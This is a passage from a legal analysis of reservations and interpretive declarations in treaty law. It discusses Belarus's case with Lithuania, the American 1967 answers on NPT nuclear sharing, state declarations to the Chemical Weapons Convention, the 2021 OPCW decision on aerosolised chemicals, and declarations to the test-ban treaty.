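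Poland objected that the declaration was "an invalid reservation devoid of any legal effects" insofar as it sought to modify treaty obligations (United Nations, 2024). Austria also sent a communication. Belarus had already answered Lithuania in an earlier note (United Nations, 2023). It accepted that other parties had every right to disagree with its interpretation, but said that their objections must not be "disguised late reservations", the same charge it was facing. Belarus later sent a further communication about the Austrian, Polish and EU notes (United Nations, 2024).

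Lithuania sued Belarus at the International Court of Justice on 19 May 2025, relying on Article 20(2) for jurisdiction, according to the Court's *Lithuania institutes proceedings against Belarus* (2025). At Lithuania's suggestion, the Court is considering jurisdiction and admissibility separately from the merits. Reform.news reported that Belarus filed its arguments on 19 January 2026 and that Lithuania's were due by 20 July. Papkou expects the arguments to address the declaration and the objections to it. Russia has asked to intervene, according to Reform.news' *Russia Seeks to Join Lithuania-Belarus Case at the International Court of Justice*. The Court has not yet ruled.

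In Lithuania's case against Belarus, the court may never classify the declaration. An interpretation cannot change Article 20, and a reservation would have come too late to have any effect. Either way, the judges must decide for themselves whether the article covers older disputes. They could instead dismiss the case on another ground, such as Belarus's argument that Lithuania did not exhaust negotiations.

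### What happens to a prohibited reservation

A disguised reservation must meet the same conditions as an open one (3.5.1). If the treaty forbids reservations, it is null and void (4.5.1), whether the other parties objected to it, accepted it or did nothing (4.5.2). The state that made it is presumed to be bound by the treaty without the reservation, unless the state has expressed a contrary intention or one is otherwise established (4.5.3). Making the reservation does not in itself make the state internationally responsible (3.3.2), although the state may break the treaty if it acts on the reservation.

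So if the treaty's duty to destroy "all its stocks" covers the army's poison, a government that "understands" otherwise must still destroy it, even if no one objected. The Guide nevertheless asks any state that considers a reservation invalid to make a reasoned objection as soon as possible. Without objections, the government may keep treating its exception as valid, and there may be no court to correct it.

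The presumption that a state making an invalid reservation remains bound is contested. Pellet listed the position of such a state among the most debated issues in the International Law Commission's work. In a 1994 comment, the Human Rights Committee said that such a state is generally bound by the whole treaty. The United States, Britain and France criticised the comment sharply. According to the Commission's summary, the governments objected that states do not expect to be bound beyond the limits they accept. Jesse Helms, a US senator, introduced a bill to stop funding American reports to the Committee until it revoked the comment. After the Committee rejected a reservation by Trinidad and Tobago in 1999, that state left the protocol that allowed individuals to complain to the Committee.

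In 1997 the Commission said that the reserving state was responsible for deciding what to do, and could modify its reservation, withdraw it, or forgo becoming a party. The 2011 presumption goes further by also covering a state that does nothing.

The objection from consent is weaker for disguised reservations than for open ones, because a government that claims only to be interpreting a treaty has told the other parties that it accepts all of it. It has little ground to object when they hold it to the whole treaty. Belarus has even less, because it had accepted Article 20 without any reservation twenty years before its declaration. But a state that makes its consent depend on one reading, as France did with its declaration on the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone, has expressed something close to the contrary intention that defeats the presumption.

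Under the Guide, a state that has made an invalid reservation may also declare "at any time" that it does not intend to be bound by the treaty without the reservation. If a monitoring body finds the reservation invalid, the Guide recommends, but does not require, that the state make any such declaration within twelve months. Read literally, the rule would let the government with the army's poison keep its stocks for years and then, when a tribunal rules against it, announce that it will not be bound without its exception. It might thereby avoid the treaty's notice period for withdrawal. To prevent this, negotiators can write into the treaty that a state making a prohibited reservation is bound without it and may leave only through the ordinary withdrawal procedure.

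## What a genuine interpretive declaration can achieve

Suppose a state has declared that "destroy" in the poison treaty includes converting the poison into a harmless compound, and nobody has called this a reservation. Another party later takes the state to arbitration, arguing that the treaty requires burning. The declaration may help the first state a little, but it cannot decide the case.

An interpretive declaration "does not modify treaty obligations", according to guideline 4.7.1 of the Guide, as reproduced by the Centre for International Law. It may, "as appropriate", be one element in interpreting the treaty. The interpreter should also consider whether other parties approved or opposed the declaration.

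### One state's view and the agreement of the parties

Under the general rule in Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes agreements that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty, and documents that some parties made and the others accepted as related to it. The interpreter also takes into account any later agreement between the parties on the treaty's meaning, and any later practice in applying the treaty that establishes their agreement. Under Article 32, the interpreter can use supplementary materials, such as the negotiating record, to confirm a meaning, or to settle it when the general rule leaves it ambiguous or produces an absurd result.

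A declaration that only its author supports does not clearly fall under either article. In 1966, the United States asked the International Law Commission to clarify whether a treaty's context included unilateral documents. Waldock answered that it included them only if the other parties had expressly or implicitly assented. Pellet concluded that a declaration without such assent can still be evidence of what one party intended, but that it can be used only to support a meaning the interpreter has reached by other means.

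Courts have mostly used interpretive declarations to corroborate a reading reached on other grounds. In *Krombach v. France* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether a higher court reviewing a criminal conviction could be limited to points of law. It relied on state practice and its own earlier decisions, then noted that a French declaration supported the result. The International Court of Justice gave a declaration even less weight in a 2009 case between Romania and Ukraine. On joining the Convention on the Law of the Sea, Romania had declared that uninhabited islands without economic life could not affect maritime boundaries between mainland coasts. The Court held that the declaration "as such has no bearing" on its interpretation. Pellet thought the words "as such" left room for using a declaration as corroboration. That is possible, but the Court did not use Romania's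 declaration that way.

A declaration carries more weight when it goes against its author's interest. In a 1950 opinion on South-West Africa, which South Africa administered under an international mandate, the Court considered South African statements that recognised continuing duties under the mandate. It held that a party's interpretation is not conclusive but has "considerable probative value" when the party recognises its own obligations. This is sensible because governments seldom exaggerate their duties. The state that wants to convert its poison should therefore expect its declaration to carry little weight, since conversion is presumably the cheaper method.

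A declaration can achieve far more if every party approves it. Under guideline 4.7.3, it "may constitute an agreement" on the treaty's interpretation. Pellet's example is the United States' declaration about the right of self-defence under the 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact, in which states renounced war. All the contracting states approved the declaration. His draft guideline provided that unanimous approval "constitutes" an agreement. The final version uses "may", presumably because some governments might welcome a declaration out of courtesy without intending to settle the treaty's legal meaning.

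Approval by only some of the parties does not establish an agreement on interpretation. The legal writer Monika Heymann argued that a reading shared by one group is not an independent factor under the Vienna Convention, because interpretation concerns the intentions of all the parties. If forty of a hundred parties to the poison treaty approve the reading on conversion, the tribunal has better evidence than one government's opinion, but the silence of the other sixty does not normally count as approval.

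### When other states rely on a declaration

Letting a state change or withdraw its interpretive declaration could be unfair to governments that have acted on it. Pellet proposed that neither the state that made a declaration nor a state that had approved it could invoke a contrary interpretation. He based this on good faith, since a government should not tell its partners one thing and a tribunal the opposite. But he also quoted the legal writer Derek Bowett's objection that estoppel usually protects people who rely on a statement of fact, while the meaning of a treaty is a question of law, and a party's mistaken view of the law should not become binding.

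The final guideline 4.7.2 is narrower than Pellet's draft. If a state modifies or withdraws its declaration, the change may not have its usual effect on interpretation "to the extent that" other parties relied on the original. Suppose a neighbour builds a conversion plant because of the first state's declaration, and the first state then announces that only burning satisfies the treaty. It may change its position, but a tribunal should not count the new reading against the neighbour. The tribunal could still find from the treaty itself that burning is necessary, because the neighbour's reliance does not make the original reading correct.

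### The American answers on nuclear sharing

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Article I bars them from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient "directly, or indirectly", and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Article II bars every other party from receiving such a transfer, making or acquiring nuclear weapons, or seeking help in making them.

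*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2025) reports that the United States began sharing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in 1954. The weapons are stationed in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American forces keep custody of them in peacetime, but the host countries' personnel train to use them in war if authorised under NATO policy. All NATO members except France also discuss nuclear policy in the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group.

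During the negotiations, the Soviet Union strongly opposed an American plan for a multilateral force, in which NATO members would have controlled nuclear weapons jointly. The United States gave up the plan but insisted on keeping its existing arrangements. The Soviet Union would not endorse these in the text, so the Americans looked for wording vague enough for both governments to accept. The two sides settled on "transfer" and "control", which the treaty does not define.

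The allies wanted to know what this wording allowed. In January 1967, American and West German officials discussed a list of twelve questions, which the United States later reduced to four. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO’s Nuclear…*, reproduces the American answers:

1. The treaty covers bombs and warheads. It does not prohibit transferring the vehicles or systems that deliver them.
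2. It does not deal with consultations and planning among allies, as long as these do not transfer weapons or control over them.
3. It does not deal with deploying American-controlled weapons on allied territory, because no transfer takes place "unless and until a decision were made to go to war". At that point the treaty "would no longer be controlling".
4. A new federated European state could inherit the nuclear status of one of its former members if it controlled its own defence and external security policy. The treaty would still prohibit transferring weapons to a multilateral body.

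### Who knew, and whether silence was acceptance

The United States shared the answers with its allies in early April 1967. On 28 April, William Foster, the American co-chair of the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament, gave them to his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin. The Soviets made no comment and did not mention NATO again in the committee while it negotiated the treaty.

Mohamed Shaker, who wrote a history of the treaty, reported that certain "key delegations" also learned of the American interpretation. But Hood found no discussion of it in the committee's records, and the United States withheld it from the public until the treaty was open for signature. The answers entered the Senate record on 9 July 1968, eight days after the treaty opened. By then, 56 states had signed.

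At least one of those states seems to have signed without knowing about them. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that Sweden had been unaware of the American position, and that letting non-nuclear states use nuclear weapons in war went against its reasons for signing. Czechoslovakia praised Articles I and II in August 1967 for leaving no loopholes. This also suggests that it did not know about the third answer, although as a Soviet ally it might have praised an agreed Soviet text in any case.

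Signature did not make these states parties, and most governments could have read the Senate hearings before ratifying. The answers were public by July 1968, and the treaty entered into force only in March 1970. But the chance to read the answers is a weak basis for finding that these states agreed to them, because a government has no duty to follow another country's parliamentary hearings. The United States was also one of the treaty's depositaries and could easily have sent the answers to everyone.

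The argument from silence is stronger against the Soviet Union. Under international law, a state may acquiesce in a position by staying silent when circumstances call for an objection. The Soviets had the text, and the Americans had warned them that official opposition to it would cause "a very serious problem". According to Alberque, the Soviets also planned to delay ratification until they had seen what the American government told Congress. They ratified on the same day as the United States, long after the answers became public.

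But the Americans had aimed for Soviet silence because they did not expect Soviet agreement. Nicholas Katzenbach, the Under Secretary of State, wrote in April 1968 that the Soviet Union "could not be expected to be bound by unilateral interpretations". The PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025), a Russian account, says only that the Soviet Union "allegedly agreed" to limited sharing. Still, the Soviets probably did acquiesce in the answers on planning and peacetime deployment. That would limit what Russia can argue now, but one state's acquiescence is not an agreement of all the parties.

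The Guide's rule on reliance limits the author of a declaration, so it would not help the United States against the Soviet Union, which had not made one. The rule is easier to apply to the United States itself. If it revived the multilateral force, other states could cite its fourth answer, in which it recognised that the treaty prohibits transfers to such a body.

### The case for lawful interpretation

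The answers on deployment and planning are probably genuine interpretations, whether or not they are correct. Stationing a bomb in Belgium is a "transfer" if the word means moving something from one place to another, but not if it means handing over possession or control. Article I mentions control separately, which might suggest that moving the weapons is enough, but the drafters may have mentioned it to prohibit handing over control of a weapon that stays where it is. A government that takes part in planning discussions has some influence over nuclear weapons, but whether that influence amounts to "control" is also open to argument.

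The negotiating record gives some support to the American reading on deployment. Earlier Soviet proposals had not ruled out stationing weapons abroad under a nuclear power's command. India complained that the final text did not try to deal with stationing or with training foreign personnel, and Mauritius noted in 1968 that the treaty did not prohibit storing nuclear weapons on the parties' territory. Both governments disliked this gap, so they had little reason to read it into the treaty.

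The parties' early conduct supports the same reading. In 1975, the first conference to review the treaty declared that all parties had "faithfully observed" Articles I and II, at a time when both the United States and the Soviet Union openly kept nuclear weapons in allied countries. However, Yugoslavia stated for the record that the conference had failed to agree on any substantive issue, and that Yugoslavia had let the document pass only to avoid blocking consensus.

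The legal writer Mika Hayashi concluded in 2021 that the NPT permits NATO's nuclear sharing. Hood doubts this, partly because Hayashi relied on secondary accounts of the negotiations that focused on the two superpowers. Hood concludes that the text, the record and later practice do not settle whether stationing, training and joint planning are lawful. That seems right, though the evidence on stationing somewhat favours the American view.

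### The case that the answers altered the bargain

Many states had wanted a much stricter treaty. The UN General Assembly had called for one "void of any loop-holes", and non-aligned states argued for prohibiting any movement of nuclear weapons to non-nuclear countries. India, which never joined the NPT, objected during the negotiations to creating a third category of state, between nuclear and non-nuclear, for the non-nuclear members of alliances.

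The third answer created something like that category. A non-aligned party gave up nuclear weapons in peace and war, but on the American reading an allied party gave them up only until its alliance decided to go to war, and its pilots could practise using them in the meantime. The non-aligned states' complaint is therefore strongest against the claim that the treaty stops applying in war.

This claim has almost no support in the text. The treaty mentions war only in the preamble, which does not imply that the duties end when war begins. Article X lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but the party must give three months' notice and explain its reasons. It would be odd to require this of a state in an emergency if the treaty lapsed automatically. The International Law Commission's 2011 draft articles on armed conflict and treaties also start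 from the principle that war does not automatically end or suspend a treaty. They came much later and are not binding, but they support the same reading.

The American answer refers to a decision to go to war, which might come before any nuclear explosion and leave most of the treaty's parties neutral. This weakens the defence one could offer that in a general nuclear war the treaty would already have failed and control of the weapons would no longer matter. The Soviet Union may have had similar ideas about its own allies. Pacific Forum (2025) cites research on plans to give Polish forces nuclear weapons in wartime. Such plans show what one government was prepared to do, but they do not establish what all the parties agreed.

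The wartime part of the third answer looks like a reservation under the ordinary test of intended legal effect, because it would free the United States from Article I in circumstances that the article does not exempt. The NPT does not mention reservations, so a reservation would have to be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. An exception that lets non-nuclear states receive nuclear weapons would probably not be. A reservation also requires written notice to other states, and publishing testimony in a Senate record does not meet that requirement.

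### The declarations of West Germany, Italy and Japan

Three American allies recorded their own views when they signed the NPT in 1969 and 1970, and again when they ratified it in 1975 and 1976. West Germany and Italy addressed much the same matters as the American answers. Both linked the treaty to their continued security within NATO and maintained that it should not hinder European unification.

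The point about unification was an interpretation of an open question, since Articles I and II do not address what happens if a nuclear and a non-nuclear state merge. One can argue that a successor state inherits weapons without anyone transferring them. The two governments did not ask for an exception for West Germany or Italy as they then existed. The references to NATO were closer to statements of policy, because neither government identified a duty it would not perform.

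Japan was less concerned with nuclear sharing. Its statements mainly urged the nuclear-weapon states to disarm and asked for equal treatment in the peaceful use of nuclear energy, including in inspections. Most of this was political and did not interpret any particular term, so under the Guide it would be neither a reservation nor an interpretive declaration. All three governments were more open than the United States had been in 1967, because they addressed their views to the other parties when they joined.

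### The review conferences up to 2026

The parties meet about every five years to review the NPT, and a document they adopt by consensus can count as a later agreement on the treaty's meaning. The 1985 conference came fairly close to such an agreement on the wartime question. The parties agreed that strict observance of Articles I and II was central to preventing further proliferation "under any circumstances". Hood reads this as confirming that the articles apply in war. NATO lawyers could reply that the phrase describes a general objective, but it is still better evidence than the third American answer, because all the participating parties accepted it.

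The conferences have not settled whether stationing is lawful. At the same 1985 meeting, Sri Lanka said placing weapons in a non-nuclear state was itself a prohibited transfer. Venezuela said in 1990 that the treaty did not explicitly prohibit stationing if the nuclear power kept control. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, called nuclear sharing a "clear violation" in 2022, and China said the parties had never universally recognised the practice.

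Under Article 31, later practice affects a treaty's meaning only if it establishes that the parties agree on the interpretation, so keeping weapons in Europe for decades does not by itself make NATO's interpretation an agreed one. Because of regular objections, the other governments' conduct does not look like consent. The objectors cannot show that the parties agreed to their interpretation either.

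Russia has weakened its own objection to NATO's nuclear sharing by defending a similar arrangement with Belarus. It told the 2015 conference that NATO's sharing was a "blatant violation" of Articles I and II, and in 2022 it again said that the practice was contrary to them. In 2023 it began moving nuclear weapons to Belarus. President Putin justified this by saying that the Americans had done the same for decades and that Russia would do it "without violating our obligations".

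The 2026 conference ended on 22 May, the third in a row without an agreed outcome, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). A dispute over Iran was a major reason. InDepthNews reported that negotiators had already removed a paragraph on nuclear sharing and extended deterrence from the draft. Even a successful conference would therefore probably have left the question open.

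The disagreement has continued. In a July column for China's state news agency, *Enhanced NATO nuclear sharing will lead to higher proliferation risks*, Guo (2026) accused NATO of a double standard that distorts the NPT's objectives. Guo noted that NATO's Nuclear Planning Group had just promised to keep strengthening its sharing arrangements, and that Finland's parliament had voted in June to lift a domestic ban on nuclear arms. If Finland ever hosts American weapons, it will need the same reading of "transfer" that the United States gave its allies in 1967.

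## Declarations to the chemical weapons and nuclear test-ban treaties

Unlike the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits reservations to its articles, but twenty-one states still attached statements when they signed or joined. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, reproduces them in *Verdrag tot verbod van de ontwikkeling, de produktie, de aanleg van voorraden*. Thirteen European governments used the same sentence about European Community law, and the Holy See offered moral support. The other seven statements, from China, Cuba, Iran, Pakistan, Sudan, Syria and the United States, mix political complaints with claims about particular duties.

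### Iran's grounds for withdrawal

When Iran ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in November 1997, it reserved "the right to withdraw from the Convention under the following circumstances": unequal treatment of the parties, disclosure of Iran's confidential information contrary to the Convention, and restrictions incompatible with the Convention's obligations.

Article XVI of the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the Convention's subject matter have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give 90 days' notice to the other parties, the depositary, the UN Security Council and the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the notice must describe the events.

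Iran may simply have been announcing which events it would consider extraordinary. All three events concern the Convention, and Article XVI leaves the decision to the withdrawing state. But Iran mentioned neither supreme interests nor notice, and its second ground would cover the leak of a single confidential document, which few people would call an extraordinary event. If Iran was claiming an easier exit than the other parties have, its statement was a reservation to Article XVI, because the limits on leaving are part of what each party accepts.

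The first reading is more convincing. Iran did not claim that it could skip the notice, or that its three grounds would suffice regardless of what Article XVI required. France had insisted on its own list of seabed areas regardless of what the treaty required, so the 1977 tribunal treated its declaration as a reservation. Iran's declaration also called for "full, unconditional" implementation of every provision, and if doubt remains, the presumption for treaties that forbid reservations favours Iran. In practice the classification matters little, since a government determined to leave could describe almost any serious grievance as a threat to its supreme interests.

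The declaration also reports an instruction from Iran's parliament. If the foreign ministry fails to secure full implementation of the Convention, the cabinet may recommend withdrawal and the Supreme National Security Council may approve it. These domestic procedures do not affect Iran's obligations to the other parties.

### Cuba and Guantanamo

Cuba ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 29 April 1997, the day it entered into force and four days after the United States ratified. It declared that it "does not assume any responsibility" for the American naval base at Guantanamo, because it does not exercise jurisdiction there and does not know whether the United States keeps chemical weapons on the base.

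Cuba's disclaimer is a fair interpretation of the Convention, although its language about "illegal occupation" is political. It resembles an exclusion of territory, which the Guide treats as a reservation if the treaty would otherwise apply there, but the Convention's main duties depend on control. Under Article I, a party must destroy the chemical weapons it owns or possesses, and any others in a place under its jurisdiction or control. Article III, which Cuba cited, separately requires a party to report weapons that another state holds on the party's territory in a place the other state controls. Cuba reported that it had no information. The United States is responsible for any weapons on the base, so the disclaimer leaves no gap in the Convention's coverage.

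Cuba also claimed "the right to require" that inspectors going to the base enter through a point in Cuban territory that its government would choose. This claim is harder to defend, because under the Convention's verification annex each inspected state designates the points where inspectors arrive. If its facilities are on another state's territory, the inspected state keeps its rights and duties in the inspection, and the host state must help the inspectors do their work on time. Cuba was claiming a choice that the annex gives to the United States, and making its help depend on the route.

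Cuba could answer that the annex was written for bases whose host states consent to them. If the claim is nevertheless a reservation, it concerns an annex, so it is impermissible only if it conflicts with the Convention's object and purpose. Sending inspectors through Havana would probably not conflict with them if the inspectors still reached the base in time, but using the route to keep inspectors away would.

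### The European sentence about Community law

Each of the thirteen European governments said it would implement the Convention "in accordance with its obligations" under the treaties establishing the European Communities, "to the extent that such rules are applicable". The twelve member states at the time made this statement when they signed in January 1993, and Austria made it when it ratified in August 1995, a few months after joining the European Union.

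The sentence probably just describes who would make some of the rules. The Community handled much of its members' foreign trade, and the Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals, so the Community would make some of the implementing rules. The Guide does not cover this kind of information about implementation.

However, the sentence could also mean that Community law would prevail in a conflict. In 2003, Germany and seven other European governments objected to very similar words in Uruguay's declaration under the Rome Statute, although the sentence about Community law was no more specific about possible conflicts. The two declarations were probably treated differently because constitutions often restrict the surrender of suspects, whereas nobody expected the Community to require its members to keep chemical weapons.

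The governments' later conduct suggests that they did not think they had made reservations. A reservation would normally have needed confirmation at ratification. Eight of the twelve confirmed the statement when they ratified, but there is no record that Denmark, France, the Netherlands or the United Kingdom did. Finland ratified in February 1995, just after joining the European Union, and did not make the statement.

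### Warnings about challenge inspections

Article IX of the Convention lets any party request a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any site in another party's territory to resolve a suspected violation. The inspected state cannot refuse. On signing, China declared that the challenge inspection provisions "should not be abused to the detriment of the security interests" of states, where those interests are unrelated to chemical weapons. When it ratified in 1997, it added that it was "firmly opposed" to abuse that endangered its sovereignty and security.

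The Convention contains much the same warning in Article IX, which requires parties to avoid unfounded requests and abuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection within twelve hours of receiving the request if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The inspected state may also protect sensitive equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons. China therefore asked for nothing new, unless it meant to decide for itself which requests were abusive, a power it did not claim.

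Pakistan copied much of the Chinese text when it ratified in October 1997, but it added a stronger sentence: "Pakistan will never allow its sovereignty and national security to be compromised." A challenge inspection always intrudes on sovereignty to some extent. If Pakistan meant that it would turn away inspectors whenever it thought its security was threatened, it was refusing the central duty in Article IX. But the preceding sentence concerns abuse of verification "for purposes unrelated to the Convention", and the two can be read together as a refusal to tolerate such abuse. Under the presumption, Pakistan's statement is therefore not a reservation, though it comes close. Another party could reasonably have asked whether Pakistan accepted that the executive council, not Pakistan, would decide whether to stop an inspection.

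Iran's declaration raises a similar doubt. It says that the Convention's implementation should not "in any way diminish or harm national security". This expresses a hope about how others will behave, but Iran would be using it as a reservation if it later cited it to refuse an inspection.

### Arguments about trade and accusations

Several declarations concern Article XI, which forbids parties to maintain trade restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the Convention and would impede the peaceful use of chemistry. China and Pakistan merely restated this rule when they demanded the abolition of export controls inconsistent with the Convention. Iran rejected any chemical export control "not envisaged in the Convention". Cuba went further and treated any unilateral restriction on peaceful trade in the field as incompatible with the Convention's object and purpose, presumably with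 the American embargo in mind.

The main target was the Australia Group, an informal forum whose members coordinate their chemical export controls. Its members read Article XI very differently. *U.S. Senate's Conditions to Ratification of the CWC* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, 1997) required the president to certify that national export restrictions were "fully compatible" with the Convention, and that every member of the group had confirmed, at a senior diplomatic level, that it agreed.

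The Senate's resolution also contained a counterpart to Iran's list. It declared that the collapse of the Australia Group, or a substantial weakening of its controls, would be a fundamental change of circumstances, which under general treaty law can sometimes justify leaving a treaty. This gave the United States a possible ground for withdrawing if the Group's trade restrictions disappeared, whereas Iran had said that it might withdraw if it faced improper ones. Iran informed every party through the depositary, but the UN record does not include the American reading of Article XI, although other states could find it in a public resolution.

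These are real disputes about interpretation, because the parties disagree about which restrictions are "incompatible" with the Convention. Iran and Cuba also seek to increase other states' duties through their readings, whereas a reservation limits the obligations of the state that makes it. No state can impose new obligations on others by declaration.

Sudan raised some of the same points when it joined in May 1999. In its first sentence, Sudan condemned "the unilateral application by a State Party to the Convention" without saying what was being applied, apparently because someone left out the words about trade restrictions. It ended by calling the OPCW "the sole international authority" for determining compliance, as Iran had done. This was probably a protest against the American missile attack that had destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum nine months earlier. The United States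 had accused the factory of making an ingredient of nerve gas. Sudan's claim about the OPCW goes too far as an interpretation, because Article IX lets parties raise suspicions with each other directly.

Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, declared that its accession did not imply recognition of Israel or entail any relations with it. The International Law Commission's Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties places such statements outside its scope, even if they aim to prevent the treaty from applying between the two states. Israel had signed the Convention but not ratified it, so there were no treaty relations for Syria to exclude.

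### What the lack of objections shows

The Dutch database files hostile notes as declarations by the states that sent them, so the "no" in its objections column for every state is weaker evidence than it seems. The column has "no" even though Mauritius registered its "strong objection" in 2020 to Britain's extension of the Convention to the Chagos Archipelago, notified in 2005.

The UN depositary's record, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, broadly confirms the result. It lists declarations and reservations under a single heading, without classifying them, and has no section for objections. Its footnotes cover notes from Argentina, Mauritius and Spain about Britain's extension of the Convention to overseas territories, and Britain's reply to Argentina. Neither record shows a formal challenge to the statements by Iran, Cuba, China, Pakistan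 or the European governments. Governments may have raised concerns in private or at OPCW meetings, which these records would not show.

The silence has little legal effect on most of the statements, because it does not count as approval of an interpretation or make a reservation to an article valid. So if Iran withdrew over a leaked document, the other parties could still argue that it had not met the conditions for withdrawal in Article XVI.

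Reservations to the annexes, unlike reservations to the articles, are allowed if they are compatible with the Convention's object and purpose. The verification annex lets the OPCW send samples to its designated laboratories, wherever they are, but the United States ratified on the condition that "no sample collected in the United States" would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. This condition limits a duty, so it is a reservation under the ordinary test. It makes independent checking harder, though inspectors can still take samples and have them analysed in an American laboratory. If the condition is compatible, another party that did not object within the usual twelve months has normally accepted it. The same would apply to Cuba's demand about the point of entry, if that is a reservation.

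Governments' silence is also some evidence of what they thought at the time. They are willing to object to statements that worry them, as they did to Uruguay's, so they probably considered most of these declarations harmless. But the European governments were poorly placed to criticise vague references to other rules. Many governments also wanted Iran, China and Pakistan in the Convention, and may have thought a legal dispute was not worthwhile.

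### The 2021 decision on aerosolised chemicals

In December 2021, the parties used their annual conference to clarify the Convention's disputed exception for law enforcement. The Convention treats all toxic chemicals as chemical weapons unless they are intended for purposes it does not prohibit and their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. One permitted purpose is "law enforcement including domestic riot control". This clearly allows police to use tear gas, but governments disagreed about whether it also allows chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as the opioid fentanyl, which can make people unconscious or stop them breathing.

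In October 2002, Russian forces released an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most from the effects of the drugs. Another government could have declared in response that it understood "law enforcement" in the Chemical Weapons Convention to exclude such methods, but the declaration would have expressed only that state's opinion.

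The conference instead adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which provides that the aerosolised use of these chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". A chemical that a government intends to use in this way therefore falls outside the law-enforcement exception and meets the definition of a chemical weapon, which Article I bans.

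The decision relies on work by the OPCW's scientific advisers, who found that these chemicals can have "a very low safety margin" as aerosols, because the aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently, and the user needs it to work quickly. The decision does not cover other permitted uses of the chemicals, such as medicine, or non-aerosol ways of delivering them. It calls for the advisers to keep reviewing the science, since the understanding depends on current knowledge.

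Fifty-two states sponsored the decision, according to OPCW (2021). Switzerland, one of them, had long been concerned about the issue, as its ambassador recalled in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn* (2021). Of the OPCW's 193 members, 85 voted for the decision, ten voted against, and the other 98 abstained or did not take part.

Dando (2020) quotes the argument that an earlier version of the proposal "would not impose any new obligations" and would only make clear what the parties understood the Convention to prohibit. Russia wanted an extensive study first, with definitions of the main terms. After the vote, its envoy Alexander Shulgin told TASS that the decision was contrary to the Convention. He also complained that it did not specify which of about 10,000 chemicals used in fields such as agriculture and medicine it covered.

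In effect, Russia was accusing the majority of making a disguised amendment. An amendment to the Convention's articles fails if one party votes against it at the amendment conference, and ten states voted against this decision. If the decision changed the law, the majority made a change that it could not have made by amendment.

Because the text says that law enforcement "includes" riot control, the term must cover more than that, and Russia can argue that police may therefore use chemicals other than tear gas. The majority can answer that the type of chemical must still suit its purpose, and that a gas likely to kill the people police are trying to rescue would not suit a rescue. Both readings seem to have been possible in 1993, but the majority's is better supported, so the decision probably interprets the treaty rather than amending it.

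That does not make the decision binding on every party. Article VIII lets the conference take decisions on any matter related to the Convention, but it does not expressly authorise a majority to settle what the Convention means. Fewer than half of the parties voted for the decision, so the decision is hard to call a later agreement on interpretation under the Vienna Convention. In a 2014 case about Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice refused to treat resolutions as such an agreement when Japan had not supported them. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* notes that the ten opponents may not feel constrained by the decision.

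Even so, the decision is worth much more than a series of national declarations. The 85 supporters would find it very hard to defend using these aerosols, and a tribunal would have the considered view of many parties, supported by scientific reasons. The opponents remain bound by the Convention, and if the majority has read it correctly, voting against the decision does not exempt them. France's *Statement by the Delegation of the French Republic* (2021) supported the decision but encouraged further discussion. This was sensible, because a wider agreement would carry more weight.

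### Iran, China and others on the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature on 24 September 1996. Article I, printed in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), forbids parties to conduct nuclear weapon tests "or any other nuclear explosion". Article XV forbids reservations to the treaty's articles and annexes. A separate protocol contains the detailed monitoring and inspection procedures, and states may make reservations to it that are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

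The CTBT is not yet in force because it lacks ratifications from nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it first. The nine include the United States, China and Iran, which have only signed, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Iran and China made their declarations when they signed. To the extent that either declaration is a reservation, the state would have to confirm it when ratifying, and Article XV would still forbid it if it concerned an article or annex.

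Iran's declaration, in Verdragenbank's *Alomvattend Kernstopverdrag*, has three parts. In the first, Iran complained that the treaty banned explosions but left other ways of developing nuclear weapons "wide open", and said that the treaty was meaningful only as a step in a phased programme of disarmament "with specific time frames". During the negotiations, Iran and twelve other states had proposed a preamble referring to such a programme with agreed time frames, according to the Acronym Institute. The final preamble calls the end of nuclear explosions a meaningful step in a systematic process of disarmament but omits the time frames, so Iran was repeating a demand that had failed. This part of the declaration was political, because Iran did not claim that it could test if the others failed to disarm. The Permanent Mission of Iran in Vienna (2026) still objected in July to reading the CTBT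 as a "mere non-proliferation instrument".

The second part of Iran's declaration comes closer to a reservation. Article IV lets parties use information from national technical means, such as their own satellites and seismic stations, as long as they respect international law. Iran said that these means had only a complementary role, that states should phase them out as the treaty's own monitoring system developed, and that they did not include espionage. The French text in the United Nations' *Traité d'interdiction complète des essais nucléaires* adds a sentence that would permit the use of these means only temporarily and only for explosions that the monitoring system did not provide for.

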